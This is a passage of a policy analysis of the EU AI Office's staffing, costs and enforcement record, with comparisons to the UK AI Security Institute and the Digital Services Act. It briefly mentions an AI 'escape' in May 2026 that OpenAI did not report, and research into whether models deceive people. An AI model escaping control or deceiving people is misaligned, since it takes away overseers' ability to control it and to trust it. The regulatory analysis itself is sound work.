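The new posts are contract positions of a type that generally lasts six years at most at the Commission. This could suit researchers who want a few years of public service. But a court case may run for most of a decade, so the people who tested the model could have left before the judges rule.

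### What does the Office cost?

The Office has no budget of its own, so outsiders can't easily see how much goes to enforcement.

If each person costs €200,000 a year, the whole Office costs roughly €28 million a year, the two enforcement units about €14 million, and a safety unit of 40 people about €8 million. Ordinary administrative posts could cost less than this, and testing could cost more because running advanced models through thousands of trials takes expensive computing power.

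The Commission also buys outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety, including on cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and biological and chemical weapons. If the money is spread over three years, it would pay for about 15 specialists at a time, at the same cost per person, adding more than a third to the safety unit.

### How many people would be enough?

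Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030, which covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. It should therefore be compared with a current figure somewhere between the 40 people in the safety unit and the 71 in both enforcement units, some of whom also supervise AI systems, rather than with the office's total staff of 140.

Any such figure depends on how many models the Office tests, how thoroughly it tests them and how many investigations it runs at once. The table shows an invented but plausible workload for one year, with 15 developers to supervise and 12 major releases. It is based on 44 working weeks per employee.

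| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | 12 releases, 4 types of risk, 4 people for 6 weeks each | 26 |
| Regular contact with developers | 2 people for each of 15 developers | 30 |
| Formal investigations | 4 at a time, 6 people on each | 24 |
| Running secure test facilities | A fixed team | 15 |
| Responding to incidents | A team with somebody always on call | 10 |
| Copyright, management and support | A fixed team | 20 |
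| **Total** | | **125** |

The testing row affects the total most. If developers release twice as many important models, testing takes 52 people and the total rises to 151. If each test also takes twice as long, testing takes about 105 people and the total rises to about 204. A recommendation of 160 staff is therefore reasonable, but so are numbers well above and below it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the figure. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so it has an interest in a high estimate. A headcount also doesn't measure skill, and ten people who have tested frontier models before may be more useful than 30 who have not. Evaluators can increasingly use AI to write and run tests, which would reduce the number of people needed, although someone must still check whether the results are meaningful.

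The 2030 date may be a bigger weakness than the figure of 160 safety staff. An office that reaches the right size in 2030 will have been too small for its first four years, when it has to settle how the law works and models are changing quickly. To grow from 40 safety staff in 2026 to 160 in 2030, the Office would have to add 30 people a year, besides replacing those who leave. If all 71 people in the two units count as safety staff, it would have to add about 22 a year.

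### Britain has more testers and fewer powers

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer, but it cannot fine a company or order a model off the market. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, or roughly €76 million.

| | AI Office's safety unit | UK AI Security Institute |
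|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Yearly cost | About €8 million for staff, by the estimate above | About €76 million, including research and computing |
| Access to models | The Commission can demand it | Developers agree to it |
| Testing before release | Legally disputed | Yes, by agreement |
| If a model is dangerous | The Commission can order changes or a withdrawal | The institute can advise the developer and the government |

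The costs are not directly comparable, because the British figure includes grants to other researchers. But the institute still has far more resources for testing than the AI Office's safety unit, even though the EU has more than six times the UK's population and, unlike the UK, has an AI law to enforce.

The institute's lack of power may help it get access. A developer can show it an unfinished model and get useful advice without worrying that a bad result will lead to a fine. With the AI Office, the developer has good reason to consult its lawyers before showing anything. But a developer can limit or end voluntary access when the tests become inconvenient, and a British minister who wanted to stop a release would have to find another law that allowed it.

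The EU could try to combine the two approaches by borrowing British expertise. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on AI safety with the UK, Canada and other countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Sharing test methods would be easy and would save the AI Office months of work. It would be harder to share results on particular models, because developers might show the institute less if they learned that it passed its findings to an authority that can fine them.

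### Four ways to add capacity

The simplest way for the AI Office to grow is to spend more of the EU's budget. Twenty more specialists would cost about €4 million a year, which is very little for the EU. Posts are harder to get than money, because the Commission's departments compete for a limited number and governments dislike paying for more officials. The next long-term budget starts in 2028, so decisions made in 2027 could determine the Office's size for seven years.

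The Office can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. This is fair to companies that comply, but it's a poor way to fund a permanent staff. The money comes only after the Office has done the work and established a breach, and it may take years longer if the company goes to court. Relying on this money would also give the Office a reason to find breaches. A regular fee like the one the largest online platforms pay would avoid these problems and cover AI models too, but legislators would have to change the AI Act to introduce it.

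Outside experts can start sooner. The scientific panel has 60 members from more than 30 countries, most of whom work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. But the members have other jobs. If each gave the Office 20 days a year, the total would be 1,200 days, equivalent to between five and six full-time employees. The panel is mainly useful for advising the Office on what to test and whether a result is convincing.

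The fourth option is to pay specialist firms to do the testing. They already have the tools and can hire quickly at market salaries. The main limit is that the Office needs enough expertise of its own to write the contract, notice a badly designed test and defend the result in court. If a regulator buys all its testing, its best contractor may also be busy working for a developer when an urgent case comes up.

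For the next two or three years, the Office would do best to buy routine tests from contractors and keep its own staff for urgent cases, disputed results and the design of new tests. It would still need more permanent staff, since contractors can't decide whether a risk is acceptable or negotiate with a company on the Commission's behalf.

### Is enforcement too slow?

Axel Voss and Brando Benifei criticised the pace of enforcement within about two months of its start. In an open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain also asked the EU to go beyond requests for information and use every step available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Other politicians doubt that the EU can have much influence. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical MEPs pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

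The Commission responds that much of its work happens before it uses any formal power. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says the Office has held them since 2025. Regnier said more bluntly in September that the Act was "fully enforced".

The Office has followed this policy. It sent formal questions to companies that ignored its informal ones about copyright, and to OpenAI and Anthropic when their voluntary answers fell short. Talks can also solve a technical problem in weeks when a formal case would take years. The Commission's defence is weaker on results, since it has not shown publicly what the talks led any developer to change, and the incidents of summer 2026 happened after the talks had been going on for months.

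OpenAI, for example, failed to report the escape in May, when the duty to report already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Two months later, OpenAI did report the break-in at Hugging Face. The Office may have dealt with the earlier failure in private, but without a public account, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the second incident because the Office had intervened or because of the incident's size.

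Four months without a fine is normal compared with the start of the Digital Services Act. The first very large platforms had to comply with that law from late August 2023. The Commission sent its first formal request about seven weeks later and opened proceedings against X after 16 weeks. Under the AI Act, the first requests came after three weeks, and after 18 weeks the Commission was reportedly close to opening proceedings. The AI Office has roughly kept pace, with a smaller team and a more technical subject.

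The lack of a fine by December 2026 is therefore not evidence that the Office is weak. The requests show that it can question dozens of companies within weeks of getting its powers and follow up when their answers are inadequate. They don't show whether it can test a frontier model well, defend a decision in court or withstand a threat of tariffs, because it has not yet publicly had to do any of these.

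If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and took as long as it did on average for its fines under the Digital Services Act, it would decide in early 2029. The evaluation of the AI Office is due before then, in August 2028. Legislators who wait for a case to finish before deciding whether the Office needs more staff or independence would miss the opportunity that the evaluation offers.

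They could judge it sooner on its evaluations. The Commission can test a model before it opens a case, and testing would use the expertise that is supposed to justify a central office. By the summer of 2028, the Office should be able to report how many models it has tested with internal access, how long the tests took and whether they found anything the developers had missed. The Commission could publish these figures every year, together with the number of complaints and requests for information, without revealing trade secrets.
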